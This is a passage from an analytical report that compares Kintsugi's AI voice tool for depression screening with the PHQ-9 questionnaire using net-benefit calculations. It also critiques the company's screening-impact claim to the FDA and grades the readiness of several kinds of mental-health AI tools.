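Here *N* is the number of patients and *p* is the threshold probability. At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, so nine false alarms cancel out one correctly identified patient. At a threshold of 20%, four false alarms do.

Kintsugi's tool has a published sensitivity of 71.3% and specificity of 73.5%. At a prevalence of 8.6%, it would correctly flag 61 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 242. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.061 − 0.242 ÷ 9, or about 0.034, which is equivalent to finding 34 depressed patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. For comparison, the table uses the 88% sensitivity and specificity that *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* quotes for the PHQ-9.

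| Approach | Depressed patients found per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice tool | 61 | 242 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| PHQ-9 | 76 | 110 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| Assess everyone | 86 | 914 | −0.016 | −0.143 |
| Assess no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, the voice tool is better than assessing everyone or no one, but it has about half the net benefit of the questionnaire. At a 20% threshold, its false alarms cancel out almost all of its benefit, because only about 20% of the people it flags are depressed.

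Net benefit leaves out the effort of testing. The difference between 0.063 and 0.034 is equivalent to finding one more depressed patient for every 34 people who fill in the questionnaire. If it takes three minutes, those 34 people spend less than two hours in total, which seems worthwhile.

These figures assume a prevalence of 8.6%, which is for the United States in general, and a clinic's may be higher. They also assume that everyone gets a definite result, but the tool gave none to about a fifth of the people in its test. The tool's net benefit at 10% would fall to about 0.027 if clinicians did nothing for those people, and rise to about 0.040 if they gave them the PHQ-9 instead.

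The 88% figure may also overstate the questionnaire's performance. With the 85% from the pooled analysis of interview studies, the questionnaire's net benefit would be 0.058 at a threshold of 10% and 0.039 at 20%. With the lower accuracy found in Botswana, it would be 0.038 at 10%, only slightly above the voice tool's, and 0.012 at 20%.

The comparison also favors the voice tool because the tool's accuracy is for predicting PHQ-9 scores, while the questionnaire's is for detecting depression at interview. Suppose the tool's chance of flagging someone depends only on whether that person scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Its sensitivity against an interview would then be 0.88 × 0.713 + 0.12 × 0.265, or 66%, and its specificity would be 68%. The net benefit would fall to 0.024 at a threshold of 10% and −0.016 at 20%, where using the tool would be worse than doing nothing. The true figures could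 be better if voices contain signs of depression that the questionnaire misses, but only a comparison with interviews can show that.

Kintsugi doesn't intend its tool to work alone, so a fairer test is to give the PHQ-9 to everyone it flags. On the same assumption, about 35% of patients would need the questionnaire. The two steps together would find 54 depressed patients per 1,000 and raise 78 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.045 at a threshold of 10%. A clinic would give about two-thirds fewer questionnaires and lose a little under a third of the net benefit. That could be worthwhile where clinicians have to read the questions aloud, but probably not where patients can answer them on a phone.

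### The dispute over how high the bar should be

In its slides for the FDA's advisers, Kintsugi argued against letting "the pursuit of perfection delay the delivery of progress". The company said that clinicians screen for depression at fewer than 4% of primary care visits in the United States, so a tool that gave a definite result at 65% of visits would bring "a 15X increase in real, usable screening impact".

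Dividing 65 by 4 gives about 16, so the claim includes both correct and incorrect results. The table lists correct results and false alarms separately. It covers 1,000 visits by different patients, 86 of whom are depressed, and uses the same accuracy figures as before.

| Approach | Results | Depressed patients found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 at 4% of visits | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| Voice tool, with results at 65% of visits | 650 | 40 | 157 |
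| PHQ-9 at 53% of visits | 530 | 40 | 58 |
| PHQ-9 at every visit | 1,000 | 76 | 110 |

The voice tool would find about 13 times as many depressed patients as current screening, which is close to what Kintsugi claims, but it would also raise about 36 times as many false alarms. The results would change little at the 75% sensitivity and specificity mentioned in the slides, where the tool would find 42 patients and raise 149 false alarms.

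Kintsugi has a reasonable case for its tool. If screening finds only 3 of 86 depressed patients, an imperfect tool could help many of the other 83, and Kintsugi's can run during a conversation without adding paperwork. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* adds that missed cases should do little harm, because the tool would supplement existing screening. That is true as long as a negative result doesn't stop a doctor from asking about depression when a patient seems low.

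However, finding patients helps only if someone can treat them. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended depression screening for all adults, provided that adequate follow-up was available. If a clinic had time for 60 follow-up assessments per 1,000 visits and gave them to people flagged by the voice tool, about 12 of those assessed would be depressed. If it gave them to people with high PHQ-9 scores instead, about 24 would be. The voice tool would still improve on finding 3, but the gain would be fourfold rather than fifteenfold.

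The 4% figure may also understate how many people clinicians screen. The voice study's abstract applies it to patients, while its introduction and Kintsugi's slides apply it to visits. If every patient visits four times a year, screening at 4% of visits could reach up to 16% of patients. Repeated screening also raises the chance of a false alarm. Someone who isn't depressed and gets a definite result at all four visits would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because the tool is likely to give the same result for the same voice.

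The best alternative is to use questionnaires more often. A clinic could send the PHQ-9 to patients' phones before each visit, which would take little staff time. If more than about 53% of patients answered, and depressed patients were as likely to answer as others, the clinic would find more depressed patients than it would with the voice tool, with far fewer false alarms. Getting that many answers may be difficult, and some patients can't read the questions or don't want to put their answers in writing.

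A lower standard is reasonable for a tool that only prompts a conversation, but it must do more than improve on almost no screening. Kintsugi's voice tool would be most useful in a service where fewer than half of patients complete a questionnaire and clinicians have time to follow up with the patients it flags. Kintsugi could have tested this by randomly assigning clinics to use the tool or send out questionnaires, then counting how many depressed patients in each group started treatment.

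### Grades for four types of tool

The grades in this table are unofficial judgements made for this report. They use NASA's nine levels and apply to the best-supported tool of each type. Where the evidence fits two neighbouring levels, the table gives the lower one, a rule borrowed from the brain stimulation review.

| Type of tool | Level | Main gate still to pass | Use the evidence supports | Evidence that would raise the grade |
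|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and wearable models for depression | 3 | 4, external validation | Research | A frozen model that beats each patient's last questionnaire score in a new group |
| Brain-imaging models for depression | 4 | 6, prospective comparison | Research | A scan that separates depression from other disorders better than an inexpensive assessment |
| Voice models for depression | 5 | 4, external validation | Supervised trials of prompts to give the PHQ-9 | Accuracy against structured interviews at several new organisations |
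| Diagnostic aids for autism | 8 | 7, effect on care | Helping a clinician diagnose children in the authorised age range | A controlled trial showing earlier support and better development |

Brain imaging ranks above phone sensing because the Japanese marker kept its accuracy at five new sites, but that doesn't make imaging more useful. The marker also flagged most people with schizophrenia, and in the large German study two questionnaires did better than any scan. Chen and colleagues consider the German study's accuracy too low for clinical use on its own.

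Voice models rank higher still because Ellipsis Health tested its model on ordinary telephone calls, which are a relevant environment in NASA's sense. But they still have to pass an earlier gate than the imaging marker does, because those calls came from the same organisation as the calls used to tune the model. A tool's engineering can be well advanced before its accuracy has had a basic test.

The autism aids have the strongest evidence, but they haven't fully passed gate 6 either. Their developers compared them with specialists' diagnoses, which is the harder half of the test, but a clinic would also want to know how much they add to a short questionnaire for parents.

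The voice grade is the least certain. If Kintsugi's unpublished pivotal study met its accuracy target, publishing it could raise the grade to 6, but only for the version the study tested.
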